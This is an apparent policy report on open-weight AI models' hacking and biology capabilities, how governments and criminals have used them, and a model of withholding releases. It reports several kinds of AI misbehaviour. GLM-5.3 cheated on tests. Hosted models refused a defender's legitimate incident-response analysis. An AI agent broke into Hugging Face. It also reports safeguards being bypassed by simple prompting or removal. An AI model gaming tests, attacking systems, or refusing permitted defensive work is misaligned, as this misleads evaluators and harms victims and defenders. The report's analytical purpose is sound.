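CAISI gave GLM-5.3 a higher score, about 61%, but it counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute generally allowed one. Z.ai's own figure was 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Baptista and Chen also report a timed test by Z.ai, in which GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247. GLM-5.3 had therefore roughly caught up with the best closed models of April, but not with those of June.

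The scoring software in the Japanese test ran the exploits and confirmed that they worked. But they attacked V8 on its own, without the *sandbox* that stops code in a real browser from reaching the rest of the computer. The vulnerabilities were also public, so GLM-5.3 may have been trained on analyses of them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found the model could carry out attacks in several stages, but also that it broke the rules of some tests. A model that cheats can score well without the skill the test is meant to measure, though a shortcut that also works on real targets would still be useful to an attacker.

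### Whether the lag is shrinking

GLM-5.3 changed what anyone can download much more than it changed how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cyber tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) published that estimate in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

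In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new and better-defended ranges. Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, just under five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes one range that imitates a small company following basic security guidance, with antivirus software on every machine and weak login methods switched off. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack there in three runs out of ten and Mythos 5 in two. That difference is not meaningful with so few runs, but the two models are clearly in the same class. Neither finished the hardest range.

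Faisal puts the cost at about $42 per successful run. If that figure excludes the seven failed runs, and each of those cost the same, each break-in cost about $140 in computing. UK AISI concluded that the lag behind the frontier had broadly held since July, while downloadable models had become more capable.

| Open-weight model | What testers measured | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
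| GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber tests | Best models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three newer network attacks | Claude Mythos 5 | Almost 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |

The lag in general ability is shorter and shows no steady trend. Epoch AI once estimated it at three months on average, and in May 2026 estimated it at four months for models released since January. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and counts the days from the release of the first public closed model with an equal score to the publication of the open model's weights. By that count, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. In 2026, Kimi K3 was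 95 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 175.

The lag in Raschka's figures also depends on the day of measurement. It grows by a day every day and drops when someone releases a stronger open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on December 3, because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days between. All these estimates also start from the closed model's release, although its developer may have been using it privately for weeks or months before that.

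A recipient government can most safely assume that it can download open-weight models with roughly the hacking ability that the best closed models had about half a year earlier. The lag shrank from 2025 to mid-2026, but there is little evidence that it has kept shrinking since.

### Safeguards on downloaded models

The five-month lag is between two models that were effectively unrestricted. UK AISI disabled the safeguards on Mythos 5 for the December test but ran Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it, and Kimi refused nothing. Most foreign governments could not have obtained an unrestricted Mythos 5 from Anthropic at any price. An open-weight model may therefore be the best hacking tool available to an attacker without privileged access, even though much better ones exist. Saxe made this argument in June in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, and expected a black market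 in hosting near-frontier open models, much like the existing ones in malware and stolen passwords, so attackers would not have to run the models themselves.

Other open-weight models also had weak safeguards. Kimi K3's did not stop it from attempting attacks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but UK AISI got past the refusals by asking again. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai had promised to strengthen GLM-5.3's safeguards before release and to reserve its most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Yet Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the released model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

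Better refusals would not solve the problem, because anyone with the weights can cheaply train the model to stop refusing. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to manipulate than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that users who host such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) says that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. A model that lacks a skill is safer than one that declines to use it. But the British result suggests that the model kept plenty of hacking ability, perhaps because an intruder can often get through a network using stolen passwords and badly configured machines, without a new exploit. Someone with the weights might also be able to train some of the missing skill back in.

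### Biology

None of these cyber results carry over to biology, where a model can only advise and a person has to do the laboratory work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological tasks, and that the model refused none of the tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. CAISI likewise found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 and the British test of Kimi K3.1 Pro covered only hacking.

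More is known about frontier models in general. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025, most of them closed. On a set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions, specialists with doctorates scored 38% and the best models beat them by up to 60%, which implies a score of about 61%. The institute also asked people without scientific training to write step-by-step laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, compared with those who used only the internet. For example, if 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded (odds of 1 to 4), 4.7 times those odds would correspond to a success rate of about 54%.

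A successful experiment takes much more than a good protocol. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) tested whether AI helps novices carry out laboratory work, in a randomised trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

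The trial is good evidence that an AI's high scores on biology questions don't automatically mean it can turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker. It is much weaker evidence that AI gives no help, because so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and a large improvement.

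The trial can show even less about later models. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro has the general ability of a closed model from September 2026, which is more than a year newer than the models the novices used. Newer models may explain practical steps better, or novices' lack of manual skill may still be the main obstacle. Only another trial could settle which. The participants were also very different from the staff of a state weapons programme, which can hire trained biologists. Such a programme might gain most from help when experiments fail, and UK AISI found that the best models' troubleshooting advice was up to 90% better than that of human experts. But neither Hong and colleagues nor the question sets measured how much faster a skilled team works with that advice.

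### From benchmark scores to harm

In cybersecurity, too, a model with a high score leads to damage only if someone is willing to attack, has a worthwhile target and a way in, and the defender doesn't react in time. People who agree on what GLM-5.3 can do still disagree about how much harm follows.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who often writes about open models, argued in early October that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview's weights had been accidentally released in April. GLM-5.3 had by then been public for over a month, and Lambert saw little sign that much had changed. A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures in widely used software followed, which commentators called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" was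 a poor word for an expensive and turbulent period.

A surge in disclosures may partly reflect defenders using the same tools, since people often report a vulnerability so that it can be fixed. We also can't tell from a count of disclosures which models found the flaws or whether anyone exploited those flaws in an attack. As of mid-September, Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, had seen no rise in attacks through previously unknown flaws. Sanabria attributed this to opportunistic criminals doing well enough with years-old flaws that victims never fixed. A five-month lag makes almost no difference to these criminals, because the models of 2025 could already help them and many victims are vulnerable to attacks that need no AI.

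The lag matters far more where attackers need an ability that has only just appeared. Developers of open-source software such as the Firefox browser often publish the code that fixes a flaw before users receive the update. Anyone who can work backwards from the fix to the flaw can attack those users in the meantime. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) had GLM-5.3 work backwards from the fixes in six Firefox releases, and it produced working exploits for roughly $1,000 each. In one case, Lambert reports, visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker copy files from the user's computer.

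While only hosted models could do this cheaply, each extra month of lag delayed the method's spread by another round of updates and gave browser makers another month to shorten the wait. Once GLM-5.3's weights were public, a government that had downloaded them could try the method on every later release.

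## How governments have used models they downloaded

Governments' documented uses of open-weight models are more ordinary than the Firefox experiment. Most involve chatbots, propaganda, surveillance or simple hacking, and the evidence for them varies in quality. A published paper shows that researchers built something, but not that an army uses it. A procurement notice shows that an army wants a tool, though the tool may never work. When an official agency or a security company blames an attack on a state, it usually keeps some of its evidence private. Press reports often rest on one of these sources.

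### ChatBIT

In June 2024, Chinese university researchers, some with ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published a paper on ChatBIT, a chatbot they had built on one of Meta's Llama models and tuned to answer military questions. According to GZERO Media's summary of a November 2024 Reuters investigation, the paper said ChatBIT would be useful for intelligence analysis, strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

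This is good evidence that people close to the Chinese military adapted an American model, but weak evidence that any unit used the result, because the paper described those military uses as future possibilities. The base model was also already either 11 or 16 months old when the paper appeared. Its age is uncertain because GZERO Media calls it Llama 2 but gives the release date of the first Llama.

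Meta said the researchers had broken its licence and that it had taken action against them, without specifying what. It also called a single outdated model irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Meta was probably right that ChatBIT itself mattered little, but the researchers could have used the same method on any newer model Meta published.

### DeepSeek in the Chinese military and police

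The Chinese military no longer needs Llama and now uses DeepSeek, a Chinese model. This can't show whether foreign weights help a state that receives them, but it is the best public example of an army trying to use an open-weight model.

Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* draws on the PLA's procurement platform. Over about six months in 2025, the platform posted dozens of notices for tools based on DeepSeek models. These were a tiny share of its notices, which number around 25,000 a day. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the biggest winners, Shanxi 100 Trust, builds its computing systems mainly on Huawei chips, which American export controls cannot keep from Chinese buyers.

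Some PLA researchers want DeepSeek to combine radar, satellite and drone data so that commanders can respond faster to electronic attack. Others at military institutes report that it sometimes gives dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. They also found that its response times fluctuated, its results were hard to reproduce on a strained network, and the tests used too few samples to be convincing. Some worry that an enemy could study the published parts of the system and learn to manipulate it.

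Chinese police are testing DeepSeek for video surveillance and for advising officers on the street. Most of these projects are still pilots, and the police mainly use the model to draft documents.

Suspected Chinese state hackers may have gone well beyond drafting documents. The security company Deepwatch describes attacks on government systems, supply chains and financial infrastructure in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. It says the operators planned the attacks with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and carried them out with Anthropic's Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands on a computer. This is a vendor's account, not an official finding.

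### Russia

Russian companies openly build on Chinese weights. T-Bank, a large Russian bank, describes its T-pro 2.0 model as a version of Alibaba's Qwen3. Yandex, the country's biggest internet company, said in 2025 that it had started training YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of Qwen 2.5. Because it began as Qwen, that model can't entirely fit the description in The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*, which presents YandexGPT as part of a "sovereign" Russian AI sector whose models are trained only on data that the state approves. These commercial products show that Chinese weights save Russian developers work, but they don't show that the Russian army or security services use Chinese weights.

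Two cases have closer links to the Russian state. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported that hackers had emailed malware called LAMEHUG to Ukrainian officials. The malware sent plain-language instructions to a Qwen coding model and ran the commands it returned, which collected information about the computer and copied documents from it. CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a group that Western governments identify as part of Russian military intelligence.

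Any competent programmer could have written those commands, so Qwen added little except perhaps some variety that made the malware harder to recognise. LAMEHUG used the model through Hugging Face's servers rather than from a downloaded copy, so Hugging Face could cancel the hackers' access keys.

The other case does involve a model on the user's own machines. CopyCop is a network of fake news websites run by John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive in Moscow. The security company Recorded Future says that Russian military intelligence supports the network. In 2025, the company found that CopyCop had switched from OpenAI's models to its own copies of Llama 3 with the safeguards removed. The network set up more than 200 new sites that year. For writing false articles, then, downloaded weights adequately replaced a hosted American model, and OpenAI could no longer see what the network was writing.

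The FSB, Russia's main domestic security agency, has had less success with a harder task. It hired a company in Kazan called Mikord to build a system named Pauk ("spider"). An AI agent would collect Russian and foreign news on a network connected to the internet. The system would combine this news with the FSB's own files on a closed network, identify political activists and forecast protests. According to The Insider, the developers could not make a stable service that worked across both networks and with complex language models. The FSB suspended the project, and its duty officers still write their daily summaries with the older collection tools. The Insider does not name a language model that Mikord tried to use, but downloading a free one would not have solved the problem of connecting the two networks.

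Russia's military depends heavily on Chinese AI, though the known examples mostly concern drones. The U.S. Army's *Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (2025) cites Ukrainian intelligence indicating that Chinese companies supply hardware and AI software for Russian drones. In 2024, Vladimir Putin also ordered closer cooperation between Chinese researchers and the AI laboratory of Sberbank, a state-owned bank. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *International Security and Estonia 2026* (2026) finds that sanctions have pushed the two countries into closer joint research on AI and robotics. Neither document identifies an open-weight language model in Russian military use. The software that lets a drone recognise a tank is usually a much smaller program trained on images, so a rule on publishing large language models would not cover it.

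### Iran and North Korea

Iranian developers have used American weights despite American sanctions. In 2024, the Iranian company Part AI published Dorna, a Persian-language model built on Meta's Llama 3. Dorna has 8 billion parameters, so it fits on one ordinary gaming chip. There is much less evidence that the Iranian state has used such models. According to the U.S. Army, the Revolutionary Guards have put AI into drones, missile systems and electronic warfare equipment, but the Army does not name a downloaded language model.

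The Iranian government has also used AI extensively against its own population. Cameras linked to the national database of biometric passports identify women not wearing headscarves, and the system can send fines and court summonses and block bank accounts without police involvement. The Insider reports that FindFace, a face-recognition product from the Russian company NtechLab, has appeared in Iran. If the authorities use FindFace to identify these women, they bought the capability from a foreign company rather than downloading a language model.

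Iran's sovereign wealth fund has put more than $100 million into AI projects. At SemiAnalysis's estimate of smuggled-server prices, that would buy roughly 300 eight-chip servers, enough to run many copies of a capable model but far too few to train a frontier one. Ali Khamenei said in 2024 that merely using AI was no advantage and that Iran had to master its deeper layers, but with that budget Iran will mostly remain a user.

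The evidence on North Korea is the least direct. *AI for Individual Rights*, a Human Rights Foundation newsletter, summarises a report by a South Korean state research institute that studied papers from North Korean universities. The institute concluded that the country probably has working face recognition, speech synthesis, voice analysis and visual tracking, mostly running on chips from 2016 to 2018 or on smuggled second-hand ones. The security services may have more or less capability than these academic papers suggest.

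North Korea could still run a published model on old chips. Nvidia's V100, its leading data-centre chip in 2018, had up to 32 gigabytes of memory. Three V100s could hold a compressed gpt-oss-120b, and 25 would be just enough to hold DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both models would run slowly, and engineers would have to adapt the software, but a few analysts could use them.

North Korean hackers use generative AI. The Insider describes agents who invent CVs, create profile photographs and change their faces and voices during video interviews to get remote jobs at Western companies. Others use language models to write malware and phishing emails. The article does not say whether they used downloaded models or hosted ones. North Korean hackers stole a record $2.1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, about 60% of the industry's losses, but that total doesn't show how much AI contributed.

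### The South Korean bank breaches

The most damaging documented attack that used an open-weight model may not have involved a government. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into South Korean banks, lenders, payment companies and cryptocurrency businesses. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reports that the regulator counted 16 firms and about 100,000 people's records, about a quarter of them from Shinhan Bank.

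The American security company CrowdStrike traced the attacker's servers and recovered records of AI sessions, which it described in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The attacker used ARTEX, a free tool for testing networks that a Chinese security engineer had published that year. ARTEX has to connect to a separate AI model. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that ARTEX mainly ran on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, and that the attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's hosted Grok 4.6 in separate sessions of Claude Code.

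Some reports describe this as an attack with Claude. Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), which carries a Reuters account, says the attacker asked Claude where criminals sell Korean data. But Claude Code can send requests to other companies' models, so a Claude Code session doesn't by itself prove that Claude answered. None of these accounts establishes whether the attacker ran DeepSeek privately or paid for its hosted service, which the company could have cut off.

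CrowdStrike did not attribute the breaches to any known group. It concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money, based on the tool and on prompts in Chinese. In one session the user asked for help with a CV. They first entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make them 19, but then gave their age as 26, along with a university education and an address in Maoming, Guangdong province. The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026) adds that the Telegram username in the CV also appeared in a suspected attack on a Chinese payment platform, which someone working for the Chinese government would be unlikely to target.

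South Korean police had not decided whether they were looking for one person or a group. China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the case. So far, the evidence points to a criminal, and nothing public shows that a state ordered the attack or knew about it.

In *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, Moon (2026) asked Adam Meyers, who leads the CrowdStrike team that investigated, what AI had enabled this relatively unskilled attacker to do. Meyers answered, "All of it." The AI tools found weaknesses in websites and carried out SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands through a web page that fails to block them. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that President Lee Jae Myung also said people could now hack easily without specialised skills.

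SQL injection is decades old, however, and criminals have long had free programs that automate much of it. A skilled team could have made the same break-ins without a language model, but AI let an unskilled person make them at many companies within days. Several of the break-ins went through systems for employees or loan brokers rather than the main banking platforms, and Meyers attributed these break-ins to poor basic security on those systems. The regulator found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms it had reviewed by October 8.

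### What the models added

The cases differ in whether the user was a government, which open-weight model it used and how good the evidence is.

| Case | Open-weight model | Main evidence | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | Meta's Llama | Published paper | Answered military questions |
| Chinese military (domestic) | DeepSeek | Procurement notices | Planned or pilot tools |
| T-Bank and Yandex | Qwen | Developers' own statements | Gave commercial products a base |
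| LAMEHUG | Qwen | Official attribution, moderate confidence | Wrote simple commands for malware |
| CopyCop | Llama 3 | Security company's report | Wrote false news articles |
| Dorna | Llama 3 | Developer's own statement | Gave a Persian chatbot a base |
| South Korean breaches | DeepSeek, GLM-5.3 | Security company's report | Helped an apparent criminal break into companies |

Most of these gains are routine. A model wrote text in another language, produced short pieces of code or saved a company the cost of training one from scratch. Such help can still do harm, since CopyCop can now fill hundreds of websites without hiring hundreds of writers. But the operators already knew how to do the work and had other ways to do it.

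Surveillance is more serious for the people who live under it, though most working systems rely on cameras and face recognition rather than large language models. A language model would let governments read messages and reports in bulk. The FSB wanted something similar from Pauk, but it failed.

None of the cases involves help with a biological or nuclear weapon, or an attack that shut down essential services. The South Korean breaches come closest to a new kind of danger because AI apparently supplied skills that the attacker lacked. An intelligence service that already employs good hackers would gain less from such help. It might gain more from using AI to attack many targets at once, as the campaign in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan may have done.

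### What held users back

Inadequate hardware limited some governments, but only for demanding work. Technical experts told The Insider that Russia's internet censorship equipment can't run all of the country's traffic through a complex AI model in real time. It can analyse stored traffic later and list suspicious sites to block. North Korea's old hardware causes a similar delay. Neither government needs many chips to write phishing emails.

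A shortage of skilled people may matter more, at least in Russia. The U.S. Army blames the slow progress of Russian military AI on sanctions, capital flight, the departure of many IT workers and a military culture that resists ideas from lower ranks. An officer with a downloaded model still needs someone to adapt it, connect it to the unit's equipment and check whether its advice is sound. Models that write software well could reduce this shortage, which is one reason the failures of 2025 may not continue.

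Data and integration are often the same problem. The Russian government wants to link the country's 15 million cameras in one national surveillance system, but by May 2026 it had connected only about 7% of them to AI, which is still about a million cameras. Connecting the other 14 million involves cables, contracts and incompatible equipment, and better model weights would not speed that up much. The PLA has more engineers and a domestic supplier of models, yet its researchers found that DeepSeek became unreliable on a strained network.

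These obstacles protect best against large projects that have to work reliably inside a bureaucracy, and much less against a small team of hackers who can use public information, try again after a failure and ignore the ministry's old databases.

### What unseen use could mean

Outsiders learned of these cases because somebody published a paper, advertised a contract, used another company's server or left records where investigators could find them. OpenAI learned of a Chinese influence operation's use of DeepSeek and Qwen only because the operator had also used ChatGPT. CrowdStrike found the sessions behind the South Korean breaches on the attacker's servers. A careful agency that runs a renamed model on a closed network would leave none of these traces.

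We can therefore infer less from a lack of public reports when a use is less likely to come to light. Let *p* be the probability, before considering whether there are any reports, that an agency is using a downloaded model for some purpose, and let *d* be the chance that the public would have heard by now if it were. If nobody has heard anything, the probability falls to *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*). Suppose *p* is 50%. For quiet work such as translating intercepted messages, *d* might be 10%, and the probability falls only to about 47%. For an attack that blacked out a large city, *d* might be 80%, and the probability falls to about 17%.

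These inputs are guesses, but they show why the lack of reports about Iranian and North Korean agencies is very weak evidence that they haven't downloaded Qwen or GLM. The absence of a known catastrophe is better evidence that nobody has yet caused one with such a model. An agency could still be preparing one, for example by using a model to find a way into a power company's network and then waiting there for years. Even after a blackout, investigators might identify the attacker without learning whether a model had helped.

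## Whom a withheld model delays, and what the delay is worth

An intelligence agency that has downloaded GLM-5.3 loses little when an American company refuses it a similar model. A small software team that wants to check its own code may lose more, because it may lack the hardware and staff to run a downloaded model. Withholding a model can therefore delay defenders more than the states it is aimed at. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model to set out the conditions under which this happens.

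### Who waits longer

Commey starts with a laboratory that has finished a model useful for both attack and defence. If the laboratory withholds it, others look for a substitute, such as a stolen copy, a distilled one or a comparable foreign release. Commey compares sophisticated adversaries, including foreign states, with the many defenders who maintain software and run networks. Each group has a constant chance of finding a substitute per unit of time, λ_S for adversaries and λ_D for defenders, and waits 1/λ on average. In Commey's illustrative baseline, λ_S is 0.95 a year and λ_D is 0.70, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43.

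Commey counts early access as worth more than late access, using a discount rate ρ of 0.35 a year. Access a year from now is then worth about 70% as much as access today. Someone who finds a substitute at time *T* has discounted access worth e^(−ρ*T*)/ρ from then on. Averaged over all possible waiting times, this comes to:

λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

That is 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30), or about 2.09, for the adversaries and 0.70 / (0.35 × 1.05), or about 1.90, for the defenders. This value rises with λ, so withholding gives the adversaries more access than it gives the defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D.

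The adversaries are still worse off than if the laboratory published the model immediately, which would give both groups 1/0.35, or about 2.86. Withholding therefore lowers the adversaries' value by 0.77 and the defenders' by 0.95. Whether that is a good trade depends on what each group would have done with the access, as well as on the two rates.

The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. If *q* is its usefulness to a group, release adds *q*e^(−λ*t*) to the group's expected capability after *t* years. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders (λ_S = 2, λ_D = 0.5), but the model is five times as useful to the adversaries. After one year, release has added 0.68 units of capability to the adversaries and 0.61 to the defenders, so the adversaries' faster substitution has not made release safe in this case.

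Restrictions on models can delay a defender, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026. An internal research model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The response team had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and first tried hosted models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Commey points out that nobody compared the hosted and self-hosted models under the same conditions, so we don't know how long the refusals delayed the team. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted self-hosted model ready for such emergencies.

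### When a state already has a substitute

Many recipient states can already download a substitute. For that case, Commey leaves the state's capability out of the comparison altogether, because withholding another model of similar ability would not change it. Publishing the model with safeguards is better than withholding it when:

Δ*b* + Δ*h* − Δ*m* > ρΔ*I*

Here Δ*h* is the harm that defenders would prevent each year with the model, and Δ*b* is the yearly value of its other benefits, such as privacy and competition. The offsetting terms are Δ*m*, the added harm each year from opportunistic attackers, and Δ*I*, a one-time expected loss because nobody can recall the weights.

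With Commey's baseline values, Δ*b* is 0.26, Δ*m* is about 0.21 and Δ*I* is 0.38. Publishing the model is better if defenders would use it to prevent more than about 0.08 units of harm a year. If opportunistic misuse did twice as much harm, that threshold would rise to about 0.29. The units are arbitrary, and Commey did not estimate these values from data. But the calculation shows that a government can accept that Iran already has an adequate model and still have good reason to oppose publishing another.

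Opportunistic attackers are people who would never steal weights or run thousands of false accounts, but would use a capable model if it were free and easy to use. They have almost no substitute while a model is withheld, so they gain nearly its full benefit when it is published. The person who broke into South Korean financial companies seems to be one of them. Safeguards that an intelligence service can remove in an afternoon may still stop some of these attackers, which is why Commey considers the safeguards worth having on open-weight models.

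Part of the irreversible loss can come from surprises after release. Toner worries, for example, that a new technique could suddenly make models that everyone already has much better at hacking.

What the state wants the model for also matters. GLM-5.3 can turn Firefox fixes into working exploits, so withholding an American model does not stop a state that has GLM-5.3 from doing this. But the best American models in July took full control of Chrome's code engine in about three times as many test cases as GLM-5.3 did. A state with GLM-5.3 has no substitute yet for that extra ability, so it would still gain from having one of those models.

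### Which policy comes out best

Commey compares four policies: keeping the model under controlled access, giving it to chosen defenders first and publishing it later, publishing the weights immediately with safeguards, and publishing them immediately with almost none. In the baseline case, adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, but the defender-first policy is still best, narrowly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. The best private period before publication is 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

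Commey then repeated the comparison at 2,048 points, varying thirteen inputs at once. Publication with safeguards was best at 43.6% of the points, defender-first access at 31.3%, controlled access at 18.3% and publication with minimal restrictions at 6.8%.

Commey chose a range for every input and spread the points evenly across those ranges, without evidence that the real values are equally likely to lie anywhere in them, so these figures are not the probabilities that each policy is right. Controlled access was best at only 7.7% of points when Commey narrowed the ranges, but at 32.3% with wider ranges, almost level with publication with safeguards at 33.4%. Defender-first access was best at 642 points, but by a negligible margin at 118 of them.

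The effect of each input on the results is more useful. The table shows how often controlled access was best when an input was in the lowest or highest quarter of its range.

| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaries' speed in finding substitutes | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Harm from opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Other benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Risk of a catastrophic failure at the provider | 25.8% | 12.7% |

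The case for export controls depends more on opportunistic misuse and the benefits of access than on how quickly states find substitutes, although that speed gets much of the attention. Someone who thinks free models will create many new criminals should favour control even if every hostile state has a substitute, while someone who thinks open weights bring large benefits to research and business will oppose it on the same evidence about Iran.

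Several of Commey's assumptions are hard to defend for open-weight models. The formulas treat attackers' and defenders' searches for a substitute as independent, but when Z.ai published GLM-5.3, both groups could download it on the same day. The formulas also hold the chance of finding a substitute constant, although in reality it jumps when a new model is released. And they treat access as all or nothing, which leaves out models that can do half of an attack. Commey acknowledges these limits but considers the fixed ranking of the policies by their other benefits the most consequential assumption. In the simulations, wider access always brings more benefit, except where the benefits of all four policies are equal. A reader who doubts that ranking should expect control to win more often than the percentages indicate.

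Commey also ranks the policies by their value to society, which can differ from their value to the laboratory. A laboratory earns money by selling access to a hosted model whether or not the delay gives defenders useful time. A company that publishes weights to undercut a rival gains users, while other people suffer most of the harm from misuse. Anthropic's preference for control and Z.ai's for openness are therefore weak evidence about which policy is safer.

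### Whether chosen defenders can finish in time

A defender-first period only helps if the defenders act before it ends and before the adversary finds a substitute. Let μ be the rate at which the chosen defenders put protection in place, and τ the length of the period in years. If μ and λ_S are constant, the chance that a defender finishes in time is:

μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

Commey's baseline sets μ at 2.5, which means the defenders take 4.8 months on average. With a half-year period and λ_S at 0.95, the chance is about 0.60. If λ_S is 2.4, so that the adversary finds a substitute in five months on average, the chance falls to about 0.47. The table gives the chance for longer periods and for faster or slower defenders.

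| Defenders' average time | Private period | Chance if adversary averages 12.6 months | Chance if adversary averages 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 6 months | 60% | 47% |
| 4.8 months | 12 months | 70% | 51% |
| 2.4 months | 6 months | 80% | 66% |
| 12 months | 6 months | 32% | 24% |

Against a fast adversary, doubling the private period raises the chance by only four percentage points, while doubling the defenders' speed raises it by nineteen. A longer period can't help much once the adversary has an equally good model. Money spent on repairing software faster may therefore do more than keeping the model private for another six months.

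Commey warns against treating UK AISI's lag of four to seven months as the adversary's average wait. The lag is measured between release dates, while the wait ends when a particular state can do a particular task by any route. A spy who steals the weights could end it much sooner. A ministry with few engineers might wait longer, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, well above the 24 that could barely hold a copy. Nobody has measured λ_S for any state.

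Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, are more optimistic about a head start. They model a race over each software flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a fix, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the published fix. In their simulations, giving both sides Mythos Preview instead of the much older GPT-4o made attacks about a quarter more frequent and barely helped defenders. Giving defenders the new model while attackers had only the previous one did help.

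Landolt and colleagues estimated that the best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks. When they varied the models' abilities to allow for uncertainty, some head start was best in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the new model. But the abilities came from five simulated experts, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, rather than from observed attacks and repairs. Landolt and colleagues also chose a cost of delay from the range in which a limited head start can be the best policy, which made that result more likely.

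The most important assumption is that attackers find no substitute during the 168 days. With λ_S at 2.4, an adversary would have about a two-in-three chance of finding one in that time. Events in 2026 also cast doubt on the assumption. Anthropic began giving defenders access to Mythos Preview on April 7, so a 168-day head start would have lasted until September 22. Before that date, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which roughly matched the best closed models of April.

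### Using the delay to repair software

Toner's adaptation buffer starts when people can clearly see that a dangerous ability is coming and ends when it is widely available. A government can lengthen the buffer by predicting the ability sooner or delaying its spread. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps people make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help. Better testing can lengthen the buffer even when nobody can delay a Chinese release.

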